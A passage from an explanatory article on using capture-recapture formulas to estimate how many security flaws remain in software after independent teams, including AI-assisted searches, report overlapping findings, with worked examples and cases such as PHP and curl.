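| Easy | 20 | 12 | 9 | 12 × 9 / 20 = 5.4 |
| Hard | 980 | 28 | 21 | 28 × 21 / 980 = 0.6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 6 |

The teams get the same three numbers as before and again estimate 200 flaws, but the program has 1,000. The first search found only 4% of them, not the estimated 20%. Because nearly all the overlap came from easy flaws, the search looked far more thorough than it was.

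AI searches are likely to have this problem because many teams use the same few models and look for the same kinds of mistake. The PHP2Shell case shows how unreliable the estimate can be. AI Central reports that Calif and Wiz each found both PHP flaws, which gives 2 × 2 / 2 = 2. If Calif found only one of them, as OpenAI's statement suggests, the formula gives 1 × 2 / 1 = 2. Either result would mean that PHP had no other flaws of this kind, but there are too few finds to establish that.

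An estimate can also be too high. If one team searches the network code and the other searches the file-handling code, they will find few or no flaws in common, and the estimate will be very large or impossible to calculate. The same happens if developers fix the flaws the first team found before the second team starts. When AISLE scanned curl in August 2026, it could not rediscover flaws that curl's developers had already fixed after earlier scans, so the lack of overlap doesn't indicate how many flaws remain.

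A maintainer who relies on too low an estimate of the bugs in a program may stop searching too soon, while too high an estimate makes a good search look superficial. The best data for these estimates would come from independent teams that search the same version of a program with different tools and exchange complete lists of the bugs they find, including those they consider minor.

The existing records are less useful. Garrity's 18 findings that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them are a sort of collision, but the formula also needs the total number of flaws everyone else had found in the same code. Defenders would most like to know how many of the flaws they find are already known to attackers, but they cannot calculate that without the attackers' list.
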